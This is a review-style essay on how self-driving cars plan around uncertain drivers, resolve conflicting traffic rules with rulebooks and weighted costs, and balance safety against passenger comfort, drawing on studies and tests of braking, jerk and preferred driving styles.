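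*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review, distinguishes passive from active contingency planners. A passive planner takes the probabilities of other drivers' actions as given. An active planner lets them depend on the car's first step, since a driver may be more likely to yield once the car has moved over. It could therefore choose actions in order to influence other drivers.

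*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) sets out a strict version for streets where parked cars or buildings block the view. At each moment, the car follows a "hopeful" plan only if a safe fallback will still exist one step later, whatever other road users do within their predicted range. Otherwise, it carries out the fallback from the previous step. As in the proof for RSS, a car that starts safe therefore always has a safe option. The guarantee also requires the predicted range to cover everything the others can do. In practice, the method limits that range to movements that traffic rules allow, so it would not cover, for example, a driver who runs a red light. Allowing for every physically possible movement would cover such cases, but could leave the car with no hopeful plan to follow and make it freeze again.

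### Merging on a real expressway

Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *EPSILON*, tested joint planning with a backup, first in simulation and then on a real car. In the simulation, a broken-down vehicle blocked the lane and the car had to merge into a queue alongside. In easy traffic, the other drivers kept 2-second gaps and yielded early. In hard traffic, they kept 1-second gaps and yielded only after the car had moved further over. The safety cost below mainly penalises speeds that RSS does not allow in the situation.

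| Planner | Speed, easy traffic | Safety cost, easy traffic | Speed, hard traffic | Safety cost, hard traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-then-plan | 11.1 m/s | 4.5 | 7.3 m/s (failed to merge) | 42.3 |
| Joint, without backup | 11.1 m/s | 3.9 | 10.7 m/s | 147.2 |
| Joint, with backup | 11.1 m/s | 3.1 | 10.8 m/s | 16.8 |

The choice of planner hardly mattered in easy traffic. In hard traffic, the car got stuck behind the broken-down vehicle when it used predict-then-plan. With joint planning but no backup, it merged on the assumption that the driver behind would yield, and nearly collided. With joint planning and a backup, it moved to a safe position beside the gap, waited for the other driver to respond and then merged, which Ding and colleagues call "push-wait-merge". The simulation favours this approach, because every simulated driver yields once the car is close enough to the centre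 of the lane.

The road tests went less smoothly. The car made four drives along a 12.5-kilometre stretch of busy urban expressway, with an entrance or exit every 500 metres on average. It started 49 lane changes and completed 40. The human driver intervened seven times, or about once every 7 kilometres, six times because of an unsafe lane change and once because of an unsafe distance. On the most congested drive, the car completed only five of eight lane changes and the driver intervened three times.

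The car used its backup plan 10 times, and the plan worked four times. On each drive, the plan failed as many times as the driver took over for an unsafe lane change. A backup plan that is safe in the planner's model can evidently fail on the road. Ding and colleagues attribute three of the seven take-overs to badly timed lane changes under noisy sensor data, two to aggressive drivers blocking the car, one to a misjudged intention and one to sudden braking by the car ahead.

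They tuned the planner to be proactive, and they say a more conservative setting would have greatly increased the distance between take-overs. Their tests show that a car can negotiate gaps in real traffic, but because they did not also drive the route with a predict-then-plan system, the tests don't show how many of the 40 lane changes a more cautious planner would have missed.

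## Traffic rules that conflict with one another

A van is double-parked in the only lane on its side of the street, beside a solid double line. The oncoming lane is empty. A car coming up behind the van may not cross the line, but it also should not obstruct traffic, so its planner has to break one of the two rules. Better predictions of what people will do would not help, because nobody is moving and the van's driver is indoors.

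*Section 21460* of the California Vehicle Code (2024) states that where there are double solid yellow lines, "a person driving a vehicle shall not drive to the left of the lines", apart from listed exceptions. It also forbids crossing double solid white lines. In the text published by FindLaw, drivers may cross to overtake if the line on their own side is broken, or to make certain turns. The California DMV's *California Driver's Handbook* also mentions exceptions for carpool lanes with an entrance on the left and for instructions at construction sites. None of these exceptions covers driving around a double-parked van.

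For *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, a Wall Street Journal article from December, Bindley (2025) interviewed Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo. Ludwick said that road rules can conflict, and gave the example of a delivery truck stopped beside a double yellow line. He said that a human would cross the line to get past, and that Waymo's cars now do the same. The change was part of a wider move towards assertive driving. One regular passenger told Bindley that she had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car while someone unloaded furniture.

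Eleven months later, some cars were apparently still getting stuck. Herger's (2026) blog post *Double Parked Box Truck Confuses 20+ Waymos* describes a video of 23 Waymos lined up behind a van on Brannan Street in San Francisco. Herger writes that the van had apparently double-parked and that the double solid line kept the cars from passing. He cites no statement from Waymo, so this explanation is his inference. The cars may instead have been waiting for a gap in oncoming traffic.

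Passing also gets harder for each car that joins a queue, so the first car's decision matters most. If every car takes up 7 metres, a queue of 23 cars is about 160 metres long, and the last car would have to pass all the others on the wrong side of the road.

### Rulebooks

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues proposed a way to write down such decisions. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving company owned by Aptiv, and used the method in its cars.

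A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero for full compliance and rises with the severity of the violation. An outcome includes the movements of everyone in the scene. No outcome is forbidden outright, because the car must still pick the least bad option when every option is bad.

How a rule is scored determines how the car behaves when it has to break the rule. If any speeding scores 1, a car that has to exceed the limit for a moment gains nothing by slowing down again. Scoring the time spent above the limit rewards slowing down, and multiplying that time by the excess speed also discourages going much too fast. For collisions with people, Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that cannot avoid a collision still brakes hard, which Uber's test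 car in Tempe did not do.

The planner ranks path *x* at least as high as path *y* if, for every rule that *x* violates more than *y*, it violates a higher-priority rule less. Two rules may have equal priority, or the rulebook may leave them unranked. Some paths then cannot be compared, and developers are free to choose between them.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that passing the van means driving 24 metres on the wrong side of the line, which takes 8 seconds at 3 metres per second and 2 seconds at 12. Checking for oncoming traffic takes another 4 seconds. If the car waits instead, it will be five minutes before the van leaves. At either speed, the car passes 1 metre from the van. The clearance rule requires 1 metre at the low speed and 1.5 metres at the high one, since someone might step out from behind the van.

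| Path | Collision | Clearance missing | Time over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 m | 0 s | 300 s |
| Cross slowly after checking | 0 | 0 m | 8 s | 10 s |
| Cross at speed | 0 | 0.5 m | 2 s | 0 s |

The planner predicts no collision on any path, so the choice depends on the other three rules:

| Priority after "no collision" | Paths from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Clearance, line, progress | Wait, cross slowly, cross at speed |
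| Clearance, progress, line | Cross slowly, wait, cross at speed |
| Progress, clearance, line | Cross at speed, cross slowly, wait |
| Clearance, then line and progress unranked | Wait or cross slowly (not comparable), then cross at speed |

Under the first order, the planner rejects crossing at speed because it does worst on clearance. Waiting and crossing slowly do equally well on clearance, so the planner chooses waiting, which keeps the car behind the line, without comparing the delays. In the last row, waiting does worse on the progress rule and crossing slowly does worse on the line rule. Neither rule outranks the other, so the rulebook does not determine which option to choose.

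The score of zero for a collision at speed is reliable only if the prediction used to calculate it is accurate. If the van hides an oncoming cyclist, the path that looked safe may actually have the worst score.

Censi and colleagues tested two priority orders for lane keeping and clearance on the planner of a nuTonomy research car, a Renault Zoe, with a stationary vehicle ahead. When lane keeping had priority, the planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle. When clearance had priority, the path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room.

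Before a car can drive by a rulebook, its developers have to add priorities among the rules until the planner can rank every path. The planner then searches a graph of possible movements for the highest-ranked path. NuTonomy's working rulebooks had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including "do not scare farm animals", would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. Grouping saves work because 200 separate rules form 19,900 pairs that someone might have to rank, while 12 groups form only 66.

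### Strict priority and weighted sums

A rulebook that ranks every rule above or below every other uses strict priority, also called lexicographic order, so no gain on a lower rule can make up for any loss on a higher one. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) points out that the usual weighted sum corresponds to giving all the rules equal rank.

Both methods can handle the van badly. If the rule against crossing the line always takes priority over making progress, the car waits for as long as the van stays, even with 22 other cars behind it. If progress always takes priority instead, the car would cross the line whenever doing so saved even one second, for example to pass a van that was already pulling away.

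A weighted sum can take account of the length of the delay. Let the planner minimise

cost = delay in seconds + 5 × seconds over the line + 100 × metres of clearance missing.

The penalty is 300 for waiting, 10 + 40 = 50 for crossing slowly, and 10 + 50 = 60 for crossing at speed, so the car crosses slowly. If the van were taller and checking for oncoming traffic took 15 seconds longer, the penalty for crossing slowly would rise to 65. The car would then cross at speed without checking, even though its view would be worse. A larger weight on clearance would fix this case, but as with the cyclist in the first section, a long enough delay would outweigh it too.

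### What people considered reasonable

In *The Reasonable Crowd* (2021), Helou, Dusi and colleagues compared a rulebook with people's judgements. The researchers, most of them at the self-driving company Motional, built 92 simulated traffic scenes and had a car drive through each in several ways, producing 576 drives. Raters on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched videos of two drives through the same scene and picked the more reasonable one. The 65 raters had to report more than 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America and pass a test with easy examples. They gave 40,560 answers on 1,682 pairs, about 24 per pair.

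Helou and colleagues measured agreement on each pair as

|votes for one drive − votes for the other| ÷ total votes,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 for a unanimous choice. Agreement was above 0.8 on 763 pairs (45%), which means that more than nine in ten raters chose the same drive. On 180 pairs (11%) it was 0.2 or less, so the split was no wider than 60 to 40.

Experts wrote the rulebook's 14 rules without seeing the raters' answers, and put avoiding collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users at the top. The rulebook left 118 pairs of drives unranked, mostly because it did not rank driving too close to a vehicle on the left against driving too close to one on the right. On the remaining pairs, its ranking matched the raters' preference 78.9% of the time. To compare the rulebook with models trained on the raters' answers, the researchers used a small decision tree for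 the pairs it left unranked.

| Method | All pairs | Pairs with least agreement | Pairs with most agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Logistic regression (a learned weighted sum) | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees voting) | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |

The median rater agreed with the group's overall preference 84.1% of the time. All three methods came fairly close to that, and the gap between the rulebook and the weighted sum is well within the margin of error. The methods did little better than chance on the most disputed pairs, but the raters hardly agreed with each other on those pairs.

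The overall scores don't show how different the mistakes were. In one pair, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 raters preferred straying, but the rulebook ranked the close pass as better because it put driving on the correct side above clearance from other vehicles. In another pair, the car hit either a vehicle or a pedestrian. The rulebook ranked hitting the vehicle as better, and 29 of 34 raters agreed, but the logistic regression and the random forest both ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

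The second mistake is far worse, and a percentage that counts all pairs equally does not reflect that. Helou and colleagues consider the rulebook arguably better than even the random forest in this respect. They could have given collisions more weight in the learned models, although about 14% of the pairs already contained one. To correct the rulebook's mistake, they suggest ignoring a violation of a higher rule when it falls below a threshold learned from data.

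The study gives only limited support for going round the van. The scenes had sunny weather, no traffic lights and no stop signs, and the other road users did not react to the car. Raters would also have found it hard to judge speed from a video. The main limitation is that none of the 14 rules concerned progress. A car that waited at a proper distance behind the van would break none of them, so this rulebook would always rank waiting above going round. The raters did accept a small excursion onto the wrong side, but to leave more room rather than to save time.

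### Planners with ranked rules in 2025 and 2026

Strict priority takes a lot of computing because the standard method needs a round of optimisation for each rule. The planner finds the lowest possible score on the top rule, then the lowest score it can reach on the second without worsening the first, and so on down the list. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to do this in one round.

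Under strict priority, tiny differences can decide the outcome. A path with violation scores of 3.005 on the higher-priority rule and 100 on the lower-priority one beats a path with scores of 3.006 and 2. To prevent this, Halder and colleagues sort violations into numbered bands. Exceeding the speed limit by 0.5 or 1 km/h could fall into the same band, while exceeding it by 10 km/h would fall into a higher one.

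Their main example has a broken-down vehicle in place of the van. Avoiding a collision comes first, then progress, then staying in the lane. The planner minimises

score = 32 × collision + 4 × progress + lane,

where collision is 0 or 1, progress runs from 0 to 6 (higher means less progress) and lane from 0 to 3. The worst lane violation adds 3 points, less than one step of progress. The worst progress and lane scores together add 27, less than a collision. This is a weighted sum, but because the bands are whole numbers with a maximum, it always gives the same ranking as strict priority.

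Passing the vehicle and returning to the lane scores 5. Passing without returning scores 6 or 7, staying in the lane and making little progress scores 20, and colliding scores 48. However, a path that violates a higher rule slightly more than another path does can still be chosen if both violations fall into the same band. Halder and colleagues reduced such errors in 10,000 simple test problems by using more bands.

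The planner in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues, 2026) gives up strict priority between rules for faster computation. It is a research prototype from the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics and sorts rules into four tiers: safety, traffic regulations, comfort and efficiency. Violations in each tier are penalised much more heavily than those in the next, but a big enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. Even collision avoidance is enforced through a penalty, and only the physical limits on speed, steering and acceleration are hard constraints. The planner makes a new plan ten times a second and records how far each plan relaxes each rule.

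In 150 simulated scenes based on Waymo recordings, the planner's average compliance with 16 safety and traffic rules was only 0.04 percentage points below that of the recorded human drivers. But its compliance was 2.3 points lower on the speed limit and 2.1 points lower on staying on drivable surfaces, mainly in the hardest scenes. Hajieghrary and colleagues also show that a test can penalise good driving. On two rules that measured how closely the car followed the recorded human path, the planner scored 10.1 points lower on average. If the human driver had waited behind the van, any car that went round it would score lower on such rules.

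The planner looks three seconds ahead, which at 3 metres per second covers only 9 of the 24 metres needed to pass the van. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the danger of such short plans. A car starts to overtake a long truck, and each short plan obeys the rules until the car reaches a no-overtaking sign without enough time to finish or space to pull back in. The planner in that paper also ranks the no-overtaking rule above traffic flow, while Halder and colleagues rank progress above staying in the lane, so the two rankings could lead to opposite responses to a blocked lane.

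*ScenicRules* (2026) argues that no single order of rules suits every setting. It presents its orders only as baselines and describes an algorithm that starts from a default order and swaps groups of rules when this brings the order closer to human preferences. In the van example, progress might outrank the rule about the line on a straight, quiet street but not just before a blind bend.

### Whether a car should break a minor rule

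The first argument for crossing the line is that waiting obstructs traffic, and a queue of 23 cars can hold up a bus or an ambulance. Human drivers also usually go round, so people behind a robotaxi expect it to do the same. Crossing slowly into an empty lane with a clear view adds little risk, because the line is there to prevent head-on collisions and the car has already checked for oncoming traffic.

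The legal objection is that the statute gives no general permission to cross when it seems sensible. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) describes planners that allow trade-offs when strictly obeying traffic law would conflict with safety. But a car waiting behind a van usually faces delay rather than danger, and delay is a weaker reason to break the law. A company's decision also differs from a driver's because the company makes it in advance for every car in its fleet.

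This is harder to accept because Waymo was less accountable than a human driver. When Bindley's article was published, California police could not cite a car without a driver, though the law was about to change. Waymo therefore did not risk the ticket that a human would for crossing the line. Ludwick also declined to comment on specific incidents of rule-breaking, so outsiders had little way to learn how the company ranked the rules.

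The car may also misjudge when to cross the line or when to return to its lane. The Washington Times (2024) reported that a Waymo with a passenger crossed a double yellow line in San Francisco to pass some cyclists, then drove at least a block on the wrong side. Waymo said the car had stayed in the oncoming lane too long. A lane can also be blocked on purpose. Potter reported in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that a Waymo tried to get past a police traffic break in November 2026.

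Halder and colleagues score the duration of a violation as well as its size, which can address part of this problem. If a planner scores only how far the car strays over the line, a path that returns at once scores no better than one that stays out for a block. The researchers also recommend that a human operator or an automated checker approve any deliberate violation, with a fallback manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision if approval is refused. When a car is stopped behind a van, there is time to ask a remote operator, as the EU's rules allow. A log like the one from Torc's planner would let an investigator see which rule the car relaxed and by how much.

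Censi and colleagues argue that national or global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after public debate. In one of their tests, the ranking of the rules changed which collision the planner chose. Two vehicles suddenly appeared 12 metres ahead and moved towards the car, which could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the oncoming lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the vehicle there more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked higher, it stayed in its lane and accepted a faster impact that would be someone else's fault. A manufacturer has an obvious interest in the second ranking, but the people in the vehicles may prefer the first.

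Legislators could remove the conflict in the van example by allowing drivers to cross a double line to pass a stationary obstruction, provided that they go slowly and can see that the oncoming lane is clear. The exception would apply to both human drivers and automated vehicles, and crossing at speed would remain an offence.

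## What passengers feel as comfortable and safe

A car that passes a parked van slowly and legally can still give a bad ride. Passengers may feel a jolt as the car brakes, become queasy as it creeps and stops, or tense up because the van is so close to the window. People often call all of this "discomfort", but a planner that reduces one kind can make another worse.

Physical comfort concerns the forces a passenger feels in the moment, but passengers can still approve of a physically uncomfortable manoeuvre. In *Balancing comfort and efficiency* (Carlowitz, Madigan and Goodridge, 2026), 41 people rode on a test track in a real automated car that braked at 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 m/s². They generally preferred the two lower rates but accepted the highest when a pedestrian had come into view unexpectedly.

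Motion sickness builds up over minutes, even if no single movement is unpleasant. Xie, Wang and He (2025) took 16 people prone to motion sickness on two rides each in a commercial driverless robotaxi in Guangzhou (*Effect of Riding Experience and HMI on Users' Trust and Riding Comfort*). Their symptoms got worse during the rides, but their trust in the car rose.

Perceived safety is how safe a person feels, which can differ from the actual risk. In *Adaptive Driving Agent*, Goldman, Harounian and colleagues (2020) showed passengers in a simulator a pedestrian suddenly crossing in front of the car. Many asked for a lower speed, although the car had enough time to stop. Passengers can also feel safe when they are not, for example in a car that is following another too closely on ice.

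Naturalness is how closely the automated driving resembles a person's own. *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, a study by Peng, Merat and colleagues in a simulator at the University of Leeds, found that thrill-seeking participants rated an aggressive style about as natural as a defensive one, but much less comfortable.

### How motion acts on the body

When a car brakes at 2 m/s², the seat and belt have to slow the passenger at the same rate. For a 75-kilogram person, this takes a force of 150 newtons, about the weight of a 15-kilogram suitcase. The head and upper body tend to keep moving forward, so the neck and trunk muscles have to hold them back. The inner ear also detects acceleration, which is why people notice braking with their eyes closed.

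Jerk determines how much time passengers' muscles have to adjust. At 1 m/s³, braking takes two seconds to build up to 2 m/s². At 10 m/s³ it takes a fifth of a second, and a passenger who did not expect it has little chance to brace. Jerk is also high at the end of a stop if the brakes stay firmly on until the wheels stop turning, because the deceleration then disappears almost at once and passengers rock back.

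Motion sickness comes mostly from slow movement, with one cycle every two to ten seconds (0.1 to 0.5 hertz). Stop-and-go traffic and winding roads both produce it. The usual explanation is a conflict between the senses, in which the inner ear detects movement that the eyes do not see or the brain did not expect. Drivers feel the same motion as their passengers but get sick less often, which Xie and colleagues attribute to drivers anticipating each turn and stop. A passenger who is reading or watching a film also stops seeing the road, and so loses the remaining clues about how the car will move.

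Researchers measure how nauseating a ride's motion is with a motion sickness dose value,

dose = √( ∫ *a*(*t*)² d*t* )

where *a*(*t*) is the acceleration at time *t*, filtered so that the most sickening frequencies count most. If every acceleration is twice as strong, the dose doubles. If the ride is twice as long, the dose rises by only about 41%. The formula describes the car's motion alone, so it gives the driver and a passenger reading a book the same dose.

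Gentler driving does not always prevent motion sickness. A planner could avoid firm braking by easing off and speeding up again every five seconds. The peak forces would be low, but the motion would repeat at 0.2 hertz, which is in the frequency range that makes people sick.

If anticipation protects drivers from motion sickness, showing passengers what the car is about to do might help them too. Xie and colleagues tested this in a robotaxi whose screen displays its planned path, covering the path on half of the rides. During each ride of about 30 minutes, participants watched documentaries they would be questioned about and rated their sickness every minute from 0 (no problems) to 10 (vomiting). Showing the path had no significant effect on sickness or trust.

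The experiment had only 16 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit. People absorbed in a film may also hardly have looked at the path. A signal that passengers can notice without looking, such as a sound, might work better. The experiment had no rides with a human driver, so it does not show whether robotaxis make people sicker than ordinary taxis.

### Measured limits for acceleration and jerk

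*Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles* (de Winkel, Irmak and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed measurements of short movements. Twenty-three students and staff from Delft University of Technology sat in a simulator built from the front half of a Toyota Yaris on a moving platform. With their eyes closed, they felt 136 pulses of motion forwards, backwards and to each side. Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s², with jerk of up to 15 m/s³.

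Participants first felt an average pulse with a discomfort score of 100, then scored the others relative to it, so a pulse that felt twice as bad scored 200. Afterwards they assigned scores to seven verbal ratings, from "excellent" to "terrible". The researchers used these scores to convert everyone's numbers to a common scale and estimate the acceleration at which one rating changes to the next.

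| Rating | Peak forward acceleration |
|---|---|
| Excellent | up to 0.28 m/s² |
| Very good | up to 0.56 m/s² |
| Good | up to 0.89 m/s² |
| So-so | up to 1.23 m/s² |
| Bad | up to 1.89 m/s² |
| Very bad | up to 2.12 m/s² |
| Terrible | above 2.12 m/s² |

The limits were 0.10 m/s² lower for backward motion, which is the direction of braking, and 0.25 m/s² lower for sideways motion. This puts the top of the "so-so" range at about 1.1 m/s² for braking and 1.0 m/s² for cornering. By this standard, ordinary driving is often unpleasant. When the researchers recorded urban driving in The Hague, the strongest 1% of accelerations exceeded 2.2 m/s².

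Unexpectedly, pulses with higher jerk caused slightly less discomfort on average, probably because they were shorter. For a smooth pulse that peaks at 1.1 m/s², raising the peak jerk from 8 to 15 m/s³ cuts the duration from about 0.9 to 0.5 seconds. Some participants said the briefest pulses were over too quickly to bother them, while others disliked the stronger kick. De Winkel and colleagues therefore do not rule out that higher jerk increases discomfort when the duration stays the same.

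The simulator also limits how far the figures apply to a real stop. Its platform could move only about half a metre from the centre, so the longest pulse lasted 2.5 seconds, whereas braking from 50 km/h at 2 m/s² takes about 7 seconds. The limit for "terrible" is slightly above the strongest pulse any participant felt. Participants could not see why the car was moving, and several said the unpredictability was itself uncomfortable.

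People in real cars tolerate more. Horn, Rossner and colleagues (2024), in *User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving*, drove 36 people aged 19 to 63 around a German test track in an automated VW Golf. The car used three deceleration profiles to slow for curves, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign. In one, deceleration rose steadily to 1 m/s². The other two imitated a professional chauffeur, who coasted for about two seconds and then braked gradually. These peaked at 1 and 1.5 m/s².

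Participants rated all three as comfortable. They seemed to prefer steady braking at the stop sign, but more people named the gentler chauffeur profile as their overall favourite. Looking away from the road did not change their comfort ratings, but it made the braking feel weaker. This is consistent with the link between reading and sickness, since a lap of the track took only about four minutes.

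| Study | Participants and setting | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| de Winkel and colleagues | 23, moving simulator, eyes closed | "So-so" up to about 1.1 m/s² |
| Horn and colleagues | 36, automated car on a test track | 1.0 and 1.5 m/s² both comfortable |
| Carlowitz and colleagues | 41, automated car on a test track | 1.5 and 2.5 m/s² preferred, 3.5 m/s² accepted for a pedestrian who appeared unexpectedly |

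Horn and colleagues review earlier studies in which estimates of comfortable peak braking ranged from 0.5 to 1.3 m/s². When the track tests are included, the figures differ by a factor of five. Much of this difference is probably due to what people could see and which question they were asked, since passengers may accept a braking rate for a pedestrian that they would not choose for a stop sign.

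Published jerk limits vary even more. Horn and colleagues cite an average of 0.53 m/s³ as the smallest difference in jerk that people notice. De Winkel and colleagues cite a 1976 survey of public transport for the view that anything above 2.9 m/s³ is unlikely to be acceptable. In a study on Swedish trains, half the passengers were uncomfortable with sideways jerk of 0.6 m/s³. The railway researchers filtered their recordings, which smooths out short peaks, so a planner that applied their limit to unfiltered jerk would be far stricter than they intended.

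There is still no settled way to test braking comfort. *Experimental Setup for the Comfort Evaluation in Automated Vehicle* (Guo, Kedia and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, proposes a standard test plan for real roads and closed courses.

Developers also build comfort limits of their own choosing into planners. *Comfort by Construction* (2026) describes a comfort envelope for learned driving systems with five limits: maximum acceleration, braking, sideways acceleration, lengthwise jerk and sideways jerk. Its normal profile uses thresholds for seated passengers, and its aggressive profile uses the extremes of observed human driving.

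None of the five numbers limits how close the car may pass to a wall. Engineers at the self-driving company Motional say that jerk and acceleration are easy to measure, but that the side clearance people find comfortable depends on the surroundings, such as a concrete barrier or the shape of the road. Trained staff at Motional therefore log uncomfortable moments on a tablet during test rides, and the company also uses biometric measurements.

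### Stopping from 50 km/h

At 50 km/h, a car travels 13.9 metres every second. A car braking steadily at a rate *a* needs *v*² / (2*a*) metres to stop from a speed *v*.

| Braking | Stopping distance | Stopping time |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s² | 48 m | 6.9 s |
| 4 m/s² | 24 m | 3.5 s |
| 8 m/s² | 12 m | 1.7 s |

These distances are calculated as if deceleration reached its full value at once. If the car limits jerk to *j* as braking builds up and as it fades, it needs an extra *va* / (2*j*) metres to stop. With a jerk limit of 1 m/s³, the gentlest stop in the table grows from 48 to 62 metres. The car can therefore stop smoothly only if it detects early that it has to stop.

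Suppose a pedestrian is crossing ahead and the car takes half a second to respond. If it detects the pedestrian 60 metres away, braking at 1.8 m/s² is enough. At 30 metres it needs 4.2 m/s², which is more than any braking rate in the test-track studies. At 15 metres it needs 12 m/s², about the most a modern car can manage.

In the last case, comfort and safety conflict. If the car brakes at 8 m/s², it hits the pedestrian at 29 km/h. If the planner caps braking at 4 m/s² for the passengers' comfort, the car hits the pedestrian at 41 km/h. A comfort limit therefore needs an exception for emergencies, like the one in the EU's rules for vehicles with standing passengers.

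The car can prevent the conflict by slowing gently, as it would for an unidentified object on the road, until it is clear whether someone at the kerb will cross. If the person is 60 metres ahead and steps out two seconds later, slowing at 1 m/s² until then cuts the braking needed from 3 to 2.1 m/s². Slowing this mildly feels "so-so" on the Delft scale.

Caution also helps when the car cannot see the pedestrian. A car that slows to 30 km/h before passing a parked van needs to brake at only 3.2 m/s² to stop for someone who steps out 15 metres ahead. Carlowitz and colleagues' participants accepted slightly harder braking than that for an unexpected pedestrian. If the car slows and speeds up at 1 m/s² and drives 30 metres at the lower speed, it loses just under 4 seconds. On a street lined with vans, staying at 30 km/h would be better than speeding up between them, because repeated slowing and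 accelerating can make passengers sick.

Passengers do not always prefer earlier, gentler braking. In one study that Horn and colleagues describe, people felt that a braking profile copied from human drivers began too soon. It peaked at only 0.81 m/s², but they found it less pleasant than faster, steady braking that peaked at 1.35 m/s². The profiles differed in both shape and strength, so it is unclear whether people disliked the shape of the human profile or its strength.

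Hard braking can be uncomfortable even when passengers can see the reason for it. Carlowitz and colleagues found that comfort at blind intersections depended more on the braking rate than on whether another vehicle was approaching. Perhaps passengers who expect a car to slow at an intersection see no reason for it to brake sharply.

### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

An obvious way to choose an autonomous car's driving style is to copy the passenger's. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want this. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile simulated route. In a later session they rode as passengers through some of the same manoeuvres in four styles: their own, another participant's, a defensive one and an aggressive one. They did not know that one of the styles was their own, which the researchers disguised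 by changing the scenery and smoothing the recordings.

The researchers scored each style's defensiveness from measurements such as the distance to the car ahead, the speed in turns and how early braking began. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. On each task, 80 to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to theirs, but 46 to 67% were wrong about which one that was. The defensiveness of the style they thought was theirs had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they preferred, but only 0.40 with that of their real style.

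So people may say they want a car that drives as they do but be dissatisfied if they get one. The evidence is weak, though. The effect was significant in only two of four tasks: changing lanes with a fast car approaching, and turning left at an intersection. In another lane-change task, participants on average preferred a more aggressive style than their own. One participant complained that a car left too much room, without knowing that the driving was their own. The statistical test also used about 60 answers from 15 people, and answers from the same person are not independent.

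The correlation may also be high because people who liked a ride decided afterwards that it resembled their own driving. Most people think they drive well, so the question about similarity may have partly measured approval of the ride.

The simulator was a projection screen and a desk with a steering wheel and pedals, and it did not move. Passengers could judge gaps and speeds by eye, but they could not feel the forces of aggressive driving. A moving simulator might have strengthened the preference for defensive driving.

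The Leeds study used such a simulator. Twelve men and twelve women, aged 20 to 49, rode along about 5 miles of simulated English road six times over two days. On each ride, they rated either comfort or naturalness at 24 points. The study tested three driving styles. Two were recordings of real drivers, one defensive and one aggressive, and the third came from a machine-learning system trained on ten people's driving.

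Participants found the defensive style the most comfortable. The odds of a higher comfort rating were four times as high for the defensive style as for the aggressive style, and seven times as high as for the machine-learning system. Participants also rated the defensive style as more natural than the aggressive one, though the odds of a higher rating were only 1.9 times as high. Among the 11 participants who scored highest for sensation seeking, the difference in naturalness was not significant, but the odds of a higher comfort rating were still 4.5 times as high for the defensive style.

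This is good evidence that people can recognise a driving style as close to their own and still not want to be driven that way. It is weaker evidence about human and machine driving in general, because each human style came from a single driver, and Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they trained the machine-learning system on few people and tuned its controls by hand. The system's speed also fluctuated more than the defensive driver's, which may be why people disliked it. The study focused on curves and speed on rural and village roads, so it does not show how people feel about merging into small gaps.

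Studies disagree on how far preferences follow people's own driving habits. Florida Atlantic University's *Do Passengers Want Self-Driving Cars to Behave More or Less Like Them?* reports no significant difference between how aggressively participants drove and how aggressively they wanted a self-driving car to drive, and concludes that people want the car to match their own driving. This would be compatible with Basu's findings if the aggressiveness scores reflected how participants saw their own driving, since her participants also preferred the style they thought was their own.

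Preferred driving style also seems to depend on age. Peng and colleagues cite a study in which drivers aged 25 to 35 preferred a replay of their own driving, while those aged 65 to 84 preferred the faster driving of the younger group. Older drivers may drive more slowly to allow for their slower reactions, and see no need for an automated car to do the same. If so, a car that copied their driving would be compensating for slow reactions it does not have.

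People might want different things as drivers and as passengers. One reason is that a driver who follows closely knows that they are watching the car ahead and are ready to brake, while a passenger can't tell whether the driver, or the software, has detected the danger. Basu and colleagues cite earlier research in which people preferred lower speeds when they were not in control.

The driver also chooses when each movement begins and has the steering wheel to hold on to, while a passenger may be looking at a phone when the car turns. Some people enjoy acceleration when they cause it themselves but not when they are passengers.

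These differences complicate any system that learns from a person's driving, because people can't demonstrate how they want to be driven. In her doctoral thesis, *Personalizing Autonomous Driving with Rich Human Guidance*, Basu therefore asked people to compare drives instead.

### Riders in working robotaxis

People who ride in real robotaxis also tend to link caution with safety, but they notice its drawbacks. In *Exploring User Needs in Fully Driverless Robotaxi*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 30 first-time riders to think aloud during 40-minute rides in Pony.ai's driverless cars in Guangzhou. The riders rated their trust from 1 to 7 every two minutes. Trust rose steadily for 11 people, fluctuated for 16, stayed constant for two and fell for one.

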